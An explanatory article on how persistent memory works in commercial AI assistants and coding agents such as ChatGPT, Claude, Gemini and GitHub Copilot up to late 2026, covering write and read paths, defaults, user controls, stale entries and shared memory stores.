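# Persistent memory in commercial AI assistants and agents since 2024: how it works, what users can control, and what it does to the assumption that each session starts fresh

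## What does it mean for an AI assistant to have persistent memory, or to be stateless?

Persistent memory is information that an AI assistant's software keeps after a conversation ends and supplies to later conversations. An assistant without it is stateless, meaning that its answers depend only on the model and what the user has typed in the current conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT got its first memory feature in April 2024. By the end of 2026, the main chatbots, coding agents and enterprise agent platforms all had some form of persistent memory. Several arguments about AI safety depend on each running copy of a model starting fresh, so the exact meaning of "fresh" matters.

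### What a bare model keeps

These assistants run on large language models, which are mostly huge collections of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit in an artificial neural network influences another. Training adjusts the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in early 2026 that they stay frozen after release, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job changes none of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the knowledge in the weights "parametric memory". This memory is the same for every user of a given model version.

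Anything else the model uses has to be in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Engineers measure that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window also has to hold the model's response, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the limit for current flagship models as a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

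A session is one conversation or agent run, from its first input to its end. An agent is a model that can act through tools, for instance by editing files. An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one session. A popular assistant has many instances running at once, all using the same weights.

When a developer sends text to a model and gets text back, the model retains nothing from the exchange. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's main developer interface as stateless by default, so a developer's program has to resend the entire history with every request to continue a conversation. In one example, a greeting uses 12 input tokens, and a follow-up request containing the greeting, a reply and a new question uses 30. A developer can also write a reply, label it as Claude's and include it in the history, and the model has no record to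 check it against.

OpenAI's developer guide calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless". Even within a single chat, then, continuity comes from software that resends the transcript with each new message. Persistent memory extends this method across chats by giving the model information from earlier ones.

### Two rules, f and g

Number the sessions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let xₜ be everything that the user and the tools put into session t, and let mₜ be the stored memory when that session starts. The output is then

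yₜ = f(xₜ, mₜ)

where f stands for the fixed weights together with the software around them. The session leaves a transcript, rₜ, which records both input and output. A write rule g turns the old memory and the transcript into the new memory:

mₜ₊₁ = g(mₜ, rₜ)

The system is stateless when m never changes, though m need not be empty. Many developers put a fixed set of instructions, the system prompt, before every conversation, and no session alters it. In a stateless system, the fortieth session has the same range of possible answers it would have had if the first thirty-nine had never happened. The same question can still get different answers, because models usually choose their words with some randomness.

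Once g does something, that guarantee goes. Substituting the second rule into the first gives, for the third session,

y₃ = f(x₃, g(g(m₁, r₁), r₂))

and the first transcript now sits inside the third output, although no weight has moved. Since r₁ includes what the model wrote in session 1, the model's own words can return to it as input.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes nearly the same pair of equations for each step of an agent's work and draws attention to this loop. The agent's actions determine what enters the store, which then shapes its next actions, so a single bad write can do damage for many steps. Du also stresses that a decent g summarises, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes, rather than just adding lines to a file. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the write rule into "formation", which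 extracts candidate memories from what just happened, and "evolution", which fits them into what is already there. They treat retrieval as a separate operation. In the notation above, retrieval belongs to f, because an instance usually sees only the part of mₜ that the software loads or a search finds.

The notation simplifies slightly. Real sessions can overlap, so two can start from the same mₜ, and some products run g mid-session or over dozens of transcripts at once.

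### A deadline moves

The write path determines what gets stored and when, while the read path determines what reaches the context window of a later session and when. A memory can fail on either path, and the two failures look identical to the user.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* uses a changed deadline as an example. To fill in the details, suppose a user tells her assistant on Monday that a grant report is due on 12 June, and the assistant saves that. On Wednesday, she opens a new session for help with a budget and mentions in passing that the funder has moved the date to 19 June. On Friday, in a third session, she types "plan next week for me" without mentioning the report.

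Whether the assistant saves the new date on Wednesday depends on its write path. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), ChatGPT's original memory wrote only during the conversation and depended on strong cues such as an explicit "remember", so a passing remark could easily leave the old date in place. As of December 2026, Claude's current memory saves topics during the chat without being asked. The older version, which Anthropic is phasing out, refreshed a summary of past chats every 24 hours, so a session opened an hour after the budget chat could still have started from 12 June. Even if the new date is saved, the old one may remain. If g only adds entries, the store now holds both dates and Friday's instance has to pick one.

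Suppose the write succeeded and the store holds only 19 June. Whether Friday's instance gets the date depends on the read path. If the software inserts the note before the user's first message, the instance has the date from the start. If the date is available only by search, something has to trigger a search, and the search has to find the right entry. Du points out that the user's latest message is often a poor query. "Why did that crash?" calls for a log from two sessions back, which may look nothing like the question. "Plan next week for me" shares no words with "grant report due 19 June".

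Loading everything every time would avoid the search problem, but a growing store eventually fills the context window, and the model uses the material less well long before that. Du cites findings that models recall material in the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end. Products therefore mix the two methods. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and opens more detailed notes as needed, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* as of December 2026. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when that seems likely to improve the answer.

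After 19 June, the entry is out of date, even though no new transcript contradicts it. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" has to become "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, or the assistant will keep recommending restaurants in the wrong country. Fixing this takes a write rule that can update entries when dates pass as well as in response to conversation.

### The kinds of memory

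Researchers often sort agent memory into categories from cognitive psychology. *Working* memory holds what is currently in the context, *episodic* memory holds dated events, *semantic* memory holds facts, and *procedural* memory holds skills. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes this as a default reference scheme. Hu and colleagues instead sort memory by form: text, changes to the model's parameters, or "latent" memory in the model's internal numerical states. *Learning to Remember* (2026) draws a similar line between parametric and nonparametric memory.

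These schemes do little to distinguish commercial products, because the memory features discussed here all store readable text outside the model's weights. It is more useful to ask who writes that text. Du calls control over storing, retrieving and discarding memories perhaps the most consequential dimension of memory design, and the least discussed.

| Kind of memory | Who writes it | When | How a later session gets it |
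|---|---|---|---|
| User-written instructions | The user or an administrator | Whenever that person edits them | The software loads them, usually at the start |
| Saved memories | The model, on request or on its own initiative | During a session | The software inserts relevant items |
| Chat-history memory | The software, by keeping or summarising transcripts | During sessions or on a schedule | A search, or a summary in the context |
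| Background synthesis | A process outside any conversation | Between sessions | A rewritten summary or store |
| An agent's own files | The agent | During a run | An index at the start, other files on demand |
| Shared stores | Any agent or person with write access | During runs or by direct edit | The agent reads files from a common folder |

User-written instructions are a borderline case of persistent memory. ChatGPT's custom instructions and Claude Code's CLAUDE.md files apply across sessions, but as long as only a person edits them, they carry over only what that person chose to write down. That changes when the user asks Claude to add a line to CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's documentation presents as a normal way to work. The file meant for the user's own rules then also contains text written by the model.

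Saved memories and searchable chat history differ in when information is selected. The model selects what to write to saved memory, and anything that isn't saved is missing from the list. With searchable history, the software keeps the transcript, and selection happens later, when a query retrieves some passages and leaves the rest.

Background synthesis goes furthest from what the user typed. Anthropic's version for agents was in research preview as of December 2026. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a run takes one existing store and between 1 and 100 past sessions. It produces a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and "new insights" added, and leaves the original store untouched. The new store can contain statements that appear in no single session. In a harmless example from Du, a user corrects a date format on three separate days, and the memory records a general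 preference for DD/MM/YYYY. This inference is probably right, but a later instance may read it as fact.

When agents share a memory store, the memory no longer belongs to a single user. In Anthropic's platform for enterprise agents, a session's state is lost when the session ends unless the developer has attached a memory store, which appears to the agent as a folder of text documents. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Using agent memory* gives a maximum of eight stores per session, each either read-only or writable. If two agents working for different people can both write to one store, a session with the first agent can change the output of the second, whose user may not know the first agent exists. Permissions limit this. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a read-only store for the whole organisation alongside writable stores for individual users.

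### Three things that resemble persistent memory

A long context window gives a model more room within one session, but its contents are lost when the session ends. Du reports results from MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks span several interdependent sessions. Agents completed over 80% of the tasks with an active memory system and roughly 45% with only a long context. This is one benchmark, built to need memory, but it suggests that a larger context window is a poor substitute for choosing and keeping the right material.

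Compaction somewhat blurs the distinction between a session's context and persistent memory. When a conversation nears the context limit, the application has the model summarise the earlier text, then replaces that text with the summary. This works much like summarising past conversations for persistent memory, except that it happens inside a session, and it loses details in a similar way. In Du's illustration, an instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first round of summarising but is gone by the third.

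Resuming an old session differs from persistent memory, which carries material into a different session. OpenAI's developer interface can store a conversation under its own identifier so that a program can resume it later on another device. OpenAI calls this interface "stateful", which is accurate in ordinary engineering language, but the model is still reading the earlier part of the same conversation, with a longer xₜ. As of December 2026, Anthropic had a short-lived equivalent in beta that expired five minutes after the last request.

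Further training changes f but not m. Anthropic's glossary defines fine-tuning as further training of an already trained model on additional data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has described using people's interactions with its Composer model as a training signal and producing a new version of the weights every five hours. One person's session can then slightly affect the model that everyone uses, and there is no entry to open, correct or delete. Memory and training can also draw on the same material. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, which is separate from the memory controls.

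*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes joining the two through an offline phase in which a model moves what it has picked up in context into its long-term weights. The paper calls part of this process "dreaming", meaning that the model generates practice data and trains on it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use the word for rewriting stored text. Google Research published a post on the method on 27 October 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* discussed it as a design that had not yet shipped. In a product built that way, the model itself would change, so f would need a subscript too, and wiping the memory store would no longer return the assistant to its starting point.

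## How did memory reach consumer chatbots, and how does each version work?

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT on 13 February 2024 with a small share of its free and paying users. In most redesigns since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to fix one of two problems. The assistant either failed to save useful information or saved it and let it go out of date.

### ChatGPT's list of notes

By 29 April 2024, all ChatGPT Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea had memory, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Free users got it in September. OpenAI wanted to save people from repeating themselves in every chat. Its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a kindergarten teacher with 25 students who prefers 50-minute lessons with follow-up activities. ChatGPT plans later lessons that way without a reminder.

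The software kept each detail as a separate item in a list. From the start, users could dictate items and the model could also add them on its own, though it added few without a strong cue. OpenAI later compared the experience to talking with someone who takes a few notes and forgets the rest.

The list could also fill up. BGR reported in 2025 that users who reached the storage limit, which OpenAI did not disclose, had to delete old items to make room. In October 2025, OpenAI started ranking saved memories for Plus and Pro subscribers by how recent they were and how often the user talked about the subject. Low-ranked items moved into the background unless the user promoted them by hand. An item could now stay on the list but presumably have little effect on a new chat.

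### Reading the old chats

OpenAI's second design let ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations even if nobody had saved them or asked it to remember them. From 10 April 2025, it could draw on all of a Plus or Pro user's past conversations as well as the list of saved items. This relied on the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, its form of background synthesis. According to OpenAI, the material from past conversations has no separate storage limit and, unlike a saved item, can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember.

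The two kinds of memory ran side by side for fourteen months. Dreaming partly made up for the list going stale, but OpenAI concluded that it was "never sufficient as a standalone memory system". An old item stayed on the list until someone removed it, even if the background process had since picked up contradictory information.

Free users got a lighter version on 3 June 2025. It drew on recent conversations and gave what OpenAI described as short-term continuity, while paying users got a longer-term understanding.

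From 16 April 2025, ChatGPT could use remembered details when writing the queries it sends to outside search providers, so a restaurant search might include a user's dietary preference. Since May 2026, its answers to Plus and Pro users may also draw on saved files and a connected Gmail account.

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Fast answers, which handles common factual questions without consulting past chats or memories. A user who asks for the Seven Wonders of the World may therefore get a reply that doesn't use memory, then ask for a dinner idea and get one that draws on two years of earlier sessions.

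### A summary in place of the list

On 4 June 2026, OpenAI released a third design, called Dreaming V3, to Plus and Pro users in the United States. It no longer needs the list. The background process maintains a broad summary of the user and revises it as new chats arrive and dates pass. OpenAI says the design is meant to fix three problems that appear when hundreds of millions of people use memory for years: stale entries, wrong entries and the cost of keeping memories up to date.

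OpenAI compared the three designs on three evaluations.

The first measures whether ChatGPT carries facts forward. Each prompt requires a fact about the user, and the model scores if its reply uses that fact correctly. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT lists the types of equipment and leaves the user to check which items are compatible. With memory, it starts from the user's camera, housing and two kinds of flash unit, recommends one trigger by part number, and warns that probably no single trigger works with both kinds of flash.

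The second covers preferences, which OpenAI defines broadly to include instructions about replies ("don't bring up Stan again"), constraints such as being vegetarian, and facts the user never framed as preferences, such as living near San Francisco. A typical test would check whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones.

The third uses questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. In OpenAI's example, once the user is home from the Singapore trip, a request for a takeaway should bring up restaurants near home.

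OpenAI reports that the new system is better at recalling relevant facts and applying preferences, and gives a "substantial lift" on questions about time. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, all three of which measure whether memory helped with a particular prompt. If the background process invents a plausible detail about someone, the score drops only if a test prompt depends on that detail.

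OpenAI's own examples show how much such details can change an answer. When a user asked for help with a few free days in Singapore after a work trip, ChatGPT with memory treated strong air conditioning as a requirement and advised against crowded food halls on the first night because of a dislike of cramped solo seating, though the request mentioned neither preference. The plan is much better than a generic one if both preferences still hold, but worse if the user had only complained about one bad dinner years ago, and it may not be obvious why.

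Cost had kept the fuller form of memory mostly with paying customers, because a background process uses computing power for every user it covers, even on days when that person asks nothing that needs memory. OpenAI says it has reduced the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users by about five times. It credits the saving with making a free version practical and with allowing more memory capacity for Plus and Pro users, whose capacity doubled, according to the release notes.

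Some users preferred the list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one person describes using saved items as "a lightweight configuration layer", meaning standing settings for how ChatGPT should behave. The automatic rewriting that removes a finished trip from the summary can also blur a rule that the user wanted kept word for word. A forum thread can't show how common this complaint is. As of October 2026, users with the option could still switch back to the list. Users can also keep such rules in custom instructions, which only they write, and in July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit on these from 1,500 to 5,000 characters on most paid plans.

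### Claude: a search, then a summary, then topics

Anthropic started in August 2025 by letting Claude search a user's old chats, at first on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, according to VentureBeat. Claude did this only when the user asked, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025). Claude uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the context window before the model answers. The search appears as a step in the chat. It covers either all chats outside projects or the chats within one project, which is a folder of related chats and files.

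Automatic memory came a month later, on 11 September 2025, for Team and Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams* says the company started with workplaces partly out of caution. It wanted Claude to remember clients, processes and priorities while avoiding sensitive conversations, and it planned more testing before a wider release. Personal Pro and Max subscribers got memory on 23 October. Before that release, Anthropic tested whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in a conversation, make Claude too accommodating or help people get around its safeguards. It found responses that needed work and changed how memory worked, but the announcement gives no figures.

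At that point, Claude's memory was still limited to paying customers, while ChatGPT had memory features on its free tier, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025). By August 2026, Claude's free users had memory too.

This first automatic version was the 24-hour summary mentioned earlier. Every new chat outside a project received it, and each project had its own summary. As of December 2026, a few Team and Enterprise organisations still had this version.

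Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the replacement, which Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date to 25 August 2026. Claude now saves short files, each on one topic, during the conversation. Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out longer office tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud, but uses no memory when it runs on the user's own computer. If someone discusses a conference agenda in chat and then asks Cowork in the cloud for a budget, Cowork already has the headcount, the city and the speakers. Whatever comes up during the Cowork task goes back into the memory that chat uses.

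The new design removes the delay of up to a day. It also makes errors easier to isolate, because a user can correct the company's old name in one file and the correction applies to every later conversation. The daily summary may have been better at detecting contradictions between chats, though, because the process that wrote it read many of them together. An instance mid-conversation has only that conversation and whatever memory the software has loaded, so it could update one topic and leave a related one wrong.

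In the old version, deleting a chat also removed its contribution from the next summary. Anthropic says that in the new version, topics from a deleted chat remain until someone deletes them separately.

Project boundaries have changed in a similar direction. In 2025, Anthropic described separate project memories as a safety guardrail that kept sensitive conversations contained. As of December 2026, a chat inside a project uses both the project's memory and the user's general memory, and chats outside the project can refer to what Claude saved in the project. One project's chats still can't use another project's memory directly. Users who want the old separation have to turn off a setting on the project's page.

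Anthropic also restricts what Claude may save to memory. By default, Claude does not save health, race, religion, politics, gender identity or similar subjects. A user can allow these, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves one. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. OpenAI's approach looks less formal. In 2024 it said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive details such as health information unless the user explicitly asked. On its October 2026 help page, OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

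OpenAI and Anthropic have in effect swapped methods. ChatGPT began with notes taken during the chat and moved to a background process that rewrites a summary. Claude's consumer memory went the other way, from a background summary to notes taken during the chat. Both companies wanted fresher memory, because nobody went back over ChatGPT's old notes and new information had to wait for Claude's next daily update. It isn't clear that either method is better overall, and Anthropic offers the background kind to developers who build agents.

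### Gemini and the data Google already has

Google's Gemini assistant also had an early feature for details that users chose to share. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini update just dropped with a game-changing memory feature* describes a "Saved Info" page where subscribers to a paid Google plan could record interests and preferences by typing them there or telling Gemini in conversation. Google later added a "Past Gemini chats" setting, which let the app consult earlier conversations without the user reminding it. 9to5Google found that Google had widely released this setting under the name "Memory" by March 2026.

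Gemini differs from the other two assistants because Google already has a lot of data about many users before they type anything. Personal Intelligence connects Gemini to the user's other Google apps. Google introduced it for paying users in January 2026 and extended it to free accounts in March. Users have to opt in, and they can choose which apps to include and turn the feature off for a single prompt. Google's *Gemini Drops* advertises it for anything from vacation plans to project plans.

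A person who has never used Gemini can therefore get a personalised answer in their first conversation. This isn't strictly persistent memory, because nothing was saved from an earlier session, but the effect on that first answer is much the same. ChatGPT's Gmail connection works on the same principle.

9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Gemini Live, the voice version of Gemini, gained access to memories of past chats and information from some connected apps, under the permissions the user had already chosen for text chats.

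### Assistants that act between chats

In an ordinary chat, memory affects how the assistant answers the user's question. OpenAI's Pulse, which it previewed for Pro users in September 2025, used memory to help decide what to research before the user asked anything. Each night it researched topics based on the person's memories, past chats and feedback, and it delivered the results the next day. It worked only with both saved memories and chat history turned on. OpenAI warned that it might suggest tips for a project the user had already finished, so outdated memories could lead to advice the user hadn't asked for. In June 2026, OpenAI began retiring Pulse and moved proactive updates into scheduled tasks.

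On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that keep working between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do alone. Since late October, some Pro users in the United States have been able to exchange text messages with their dot, which can also text first. OpenAI says the dot has the same memory and connections over text as in the ChatGPT app.

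Chatbot sessions have a clear start and end. The boundaries are harder to identify with a dot, which may start a piece of work in the app, continue it overnight and report by text in the morning. Engineers could still divide that work into separate runs, each with its own context window, but the product depends on the runs not starting fresh.

OpenAI also lets ChatGPT draw on activity outside conversations. Computer History, an optional feature of the Mac app since August 2026, records a user's interactions with chosen apps and websites so that ChatGPT can pick up unfinished work. It doesn't capture screenshots or audio, and it works only when memory is on.

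### Taking memories to a rival

Because consumer memories are readable text, people can move them between companies. Since September 2025, Anthropic has published instructions for importing memories from another assistant into Claude and for exporting Claude's memories for backup or migration. As of December 2026, Anthropic still describes the feature as experimental. Google's version also transfers past chats from other AI providers, which Google says takes a few clicks.

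The longer someone uses an assistant, the more they lose by leaving it. One participant in the forum thread about saved memories said that ChatGPT's old list was a big part of their reason for staying. A user who can bring two years of context to a competitor can switch more easily.

It also means that a new assistant's first session may not start fresh. In the earlier notation, switching companies changes the model and software behind f, but m₁ already contains the imported memories. Some of these may be text that the previous company's model wrote about the user, which the new model reads as background. If the user imports only the memories, the new assistant has no transcripts to check them against, so a wrong inference by the first assistant can persist. Importing the old chats as well, as Google allows, at least gives the new assistant the evidence behind the inference.

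### Who chooses, and who has to opt in

The table gives the position at each release, except where it states a later date.

| Product and date | Kind of memory | Default |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from April 2024 | List of saved memories | On in most countries; off in the EU as of 2025 |
| ChatGPT, April to June 2025 | Chat history with the first background synthesis | On outside Europe for users who already had memory on; off in the EU, UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein |
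| ChatGPT, from June 2026 | Summary from background synthesis | Replaces the list as it reaches each account, with an option to switch back; off in regulated workspaces |
| Claude, from August 2025 | Search of past chats | Works when the user asks |
| Claude, September to October 2025 | Summary updated every 24 hours | Users enable it in settings |
| Claude, from August 2026 | Topics saved during the chat, shared with Cowork | On for personal plans; off for members of work plans, except in most organisations created since 31 October 2026 |
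| Gemini, January to March 2026 | Personal Intelligence, using other Google apps | Users opt in |
| ChatGPT Computer History, from August 2026 | Record of activity on a Mac | Off |
| OpenAI dots, from September 2026 | Agent memory shared between app and texts | The user creates a dot; off for Enterprise |

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have moved from memories that users request to memories that the system selects. ChatGPT's original memory system could save things unprompted but usually saved them only when cued. Its successor selects what to remember from a user's whole history. Within about a year, Claude went from searching on request to saving topics automatically. Users can still tell either assistant to remember something.

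The move from opt-in to on by default is less uniform, but Claude is a good example of it. In October 2025, Anthropic told Pro and Max subscribers to enable memory in settings, and by August 2026 it was on by default for everyone with a personal account. Memory is now also on by default for members of most organisations created on or after 31 October 2026, unless a member had already turned it off with the same account.

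ChatGPT's defaults changed less, because memory was already on in most of the world. OpenAI carried users' earlier choices over to new designs. Outside Europe, people who had left the list of saved facts on in 2024 received chat-history memory automatically in 2025, while those who had opted out stayed out. Someone who had accepted a short list of facts therefore ended up with a system that reads every past conversation, without making a new decision. In the European countries in the table, users had to turn on chat-history memory themselves.

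Companies have been more careful with data from outside the chat, but defaults are loosening there too. People still have to connect their health records to ChatGPT. Since September 2026, however, the default for new connections has let ChatGPT use those records whenever they are relevant without asking each time, except for sensitive actions. OpenAI justified the change by reporting that more than 70% of health feature users had already chosen that setting.

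## How do coding agents carry knowledge from one session to the next?

A coding agent can relearn much of a project by reading its repository, the shared folder where a team of developers keeps the code, documentation and history of past changes. Anything added there in one session is available in the next. But the repository often lacks other useful knowledge, such as a developer's correction from an earlier session or the fact that changing one file means changing two others. Coding agents carry this knowledge over in files that people write, notes that the model writes, or both.

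### Claude Code: instructions and notes

Claude Code carries knowledge between sessions through instructions that people write in files named CLAUDE.md and notes that Claude writes for itself in a separate folder. Anthropic calls the note-taking feature auto memory. It requires Claude Code version 2.1.59 or later and, as of November 2026, is on by default for sessions that run on the developer's own machine.

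A CLAUDE.md file in the project folder is shared with the whole team along with the code. One in the developer's home folder applies to all of that person's projects, and an organisation can install another on every machine it manages. Claude Code joins all the files that apply, broadest first, and adds them to the context after the system prompt, as if the user had typed them. Later files don't override earlier ones, so if a developer's personal file requires tabs and the project file requires spaces, Claude may follow either.

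Anthropic recommends using these files for build commands, conventions and any correction the developer has had to type twice. It advises keeping each file under 200 lines because Claude follows long files less reliably. It also recommends making each rule concrete enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly".

Claude's own notes cover four kinds of information: the user's role and preferences, corrections and approvals, decisions and deadlines that the code doesn't show, and where to find information outside the project, such as in an issue tracker. Claude decides what is worth saving and often saves nothing.

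During 2026, Anthropic narrowed the rule for what Claude saves. In June, Anthropic said Claude saved architecture notes and debugging insights, among other things. By November, Claude was skipping anything it could work out from the code, including architecture and debugging notes. An architecture note can go out of date as soon as someone changes the code, so the narrower rule probably leaves fewer stale notes.

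The notes are kept on the developer's machine, in a folder under `~/.claude/projects/`. All work on one repository uses the same folder, so a correction made while fixing the payment page can be available in a later session on the login page. The notes aren't copied to other machines or to cloud sessions. Two colleagues on the same project share its CLAUDE.md but build up separate auto memories, so Claude may behave differently for each of them.

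Each memory has its own file, listed in an index called MEMORY.md, which has a loading limit of 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The software checks the index's size after Claude writes to it and, if it is near the limit, reminds Claude to merge or drop stale entries. If the index is over the limit, the write still succeeds, but Claude gets an error with an instruction to rewrite the index, because the next session won't load the excess. Claude chooses which entries to drop. If it doesn't shorten the index, a note can remain on disk while later sessions start without any pointer to it.

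Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps auto memory files until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. A note can therefore outlast the transcript of the conversation that produced it, and then nobody can check the note against what the developer typed. Claude Code does record when Claude last wrote each note, which helps a reader judge its age.

Claude can hand parts of a task to subagents, which are helper instances with their own context windows. Most subagents start without the main conversation's auto memory notes. The exception is a fork, which inherits the whole parent conversation. A developer can also give a subagent its own memory folder.

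Anthropic describes both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as "context, not enforced configuration". A line in CLAUDE.md that forbids pushing code straight to the main branch makes Claude less likely to do it, but doesn't prevent it. To block it, a developer needs a permission rule or a hook. The software enforces both, whatever Claude decides. A hook is a script that runs at a fixed point, such as before Claude uses a tool, and can block the action. A bad note can therefore change what Claude tries to do, but it can't by itself lift a block that the software enforces.

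### GitHub Copilot: checking a note against the code

GitHub, which hosts code repositories, took a different approach with Copilot Memory, which lets three Copilot coding agents use the same stored facts about a repository. One agent writes changes in the cloud, one reviews changes, and one works in a developer's terminal.

Developers often work on several branches, or parallel versions of the code, at once. An agent might notice a convention on one branch that the team later changes or never adopts. GitHub therefore stores each memory with citations to specific lines of code, and the agent checks those lines before relying on the memory. GitHub also considered a background process that would merge duplicate memories, settle conflicts and remove stale ones, but judged it too complex and expensive to start with at its scale.

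In GitHub's example, Copilot reviews a pull request (a proposed set of changes) and sees that an experienced developer has updated the version number to "v2.1.4" in three files, one each for the client software, the server and the documentation. Copilot stores the fact that the three numbers must match, along with the file and line number of each. It also stores the reason, which is that a mismatch could break the connection between client and server or cause subtle bugs.

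When a later session starts, the software adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt. Suppose the new task is to raise the version number on the server. The prompt includes an instruction to open the three cited lines before using the memory, which takes a few quick file reads. If those lines support the memory, the agent updates all three files. If a newer developer submits a change to only one file, Copilot's reviewer can point out the other two.

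If the agent checks a memory and finds that the code contradicts it, or that the cited lines no longer exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the memory is still accurate and proves useful, the agent stores it again with a new date. As of November 2026, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, an agent can upvote a memory it has verified instead of storing a duplicate, and can downvote an outdated one.

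This check catches many stale facts, but the three lines show only that the version numbers match today, not that they have to match. If someone changes only the server's number to v2.2.0, the next agent has to work out whether the mismatch is the mistake the memory was meant to catch or whether the team now numbers the server separately.

The check also depends on a model following its prompt. GitHub's engineers wrote that the agent "is prompted to verify" a memory. GitHub promised in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* that Copilot never uses stale or inaccurate context, but the engineering description doesn't support a guarantee that strong.

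### A 28-day limit that can keep moving

In January 2026, GitHub announced that memories would expire after 28 days. According to its fuller documentation, as of June, GitHub deletes a memory after 28 days without use, and each successful check and use may restart the 28-day period. If so, a memory that agents store on 1 January and renew every three weeks would still be there on 31 December.

Expiry therefore depends more on how recently agents used a memory than on how old it is. A correct note about a yearly task would disappear within a month, while a slightly wrong note about everyday work could survive as long as agents kept accepting it. In the design GitHub's engineers described, the software loaded the most recent memories into the next prompt, so renewing a memory also made it more likely to appear there, where it could be used and renewed again.

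Copilot creates these facts only in response to actions by people with write access to the repository, but anyone with Copilot Memory there can benefit from them. GitHub presents this sharing as a way to pass knowledge from experienced developers to newcomers. It also means one developer's session can change what a colleague's agent does, even if the colleague has never used Copilot on that repository.

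### GitHub's tests

GitHub published three kinds of evidence for this system, all from its own tests.

In the first, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently checked the citations, noticed the contradictions and stored corrections. A citation check is best suited to catching errors like these. GitHub describes no test of memories that cited real, relevant lines but drew the wrong conclusion from them, as could happen in the version-number example.

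For the second test, GitHub had agents fill the memory by working through older tasks from each repository. To make the memory realistically messy, it included a disproportionate number of memories from branches that developers had abandoned or closed without merging. Copilot then reviewed a separate set of pull requests. Even with this messy memory, it made small gains: precision (the share of its findings that were right) rose by 3%, and recall (the share of real problems that it found) rose by 4%.

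The third kind of evidence came from A/B tests, which compare users with and without a feature. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For code review, 77% of feedback was positive with memory and 75% without.

The merge result is the more impressive of the two. The share of pull requests that developers didn't merge fell from 17% to 10%, a drop of about two-fifths. The difference in review feedback is only two percentage points, but GitHub gives a p-value below 0.00001 for both results, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. GitHub doesn't give sample sizes, but if the groups were the same size and the ratings independent, a standard test would need roughly 18,000 ratings per group to reach that p-value with a two-point difference.

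A merge shows that a developer accepted the change, but the change may still be incorrect. An agent that remembers the team's naming style may get more work accepted partly because the work looks familiar. An average across many users could also hide occasional harm from a bad memory. Still, the A/B tests involved real developers doing their ordinary work, so the results are better evidence of usefulness than those from a benchmark designed to require memory.

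### From opt-in to default, and from projects to people

Copilot Memory began as an opt-in preview for all paid plans in January 2026. In March, GitHub turned it on by default for the individual Pro and Pro+ plans. Organisations still have to enable it, according to GitHub's *Managing Copilot Memory for an organization or enterprise*, but once an administrator does, it is on for every member who doesn't opt out.

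During 2026, GitHub also added user preferences to Copilot Memory, such as a developer's usual tools or preferred style of explanation. Unlike facts about a repository, which stay in that repository, preferences follow a person from project to project. GitHub introduced them on individual plans first and extended them to company plans in June (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*). Administrators of company plans can export and bulk-delete preferences. Companies that had already allowed memory for repository facts got preferences automatically, as many ChatGPT users had with chat-history memory.

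A user's preference for short explanations can't be traced to a line of code, so Copilot may cite the user's own words instead. GitHub says only that Copilot uses its "best judgment" about whether such a preference still applies. The tests with false memories don't cover this kind of check. Copilot's code reviewer ignores preferences and uses only repository facts.

GitHub has tried to make private preferences harder to confuse with shared facts. Since May 2026, the permission prompt for a new memory has shown whether it will be visible only to the user or to everyone who contributes to the repository, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

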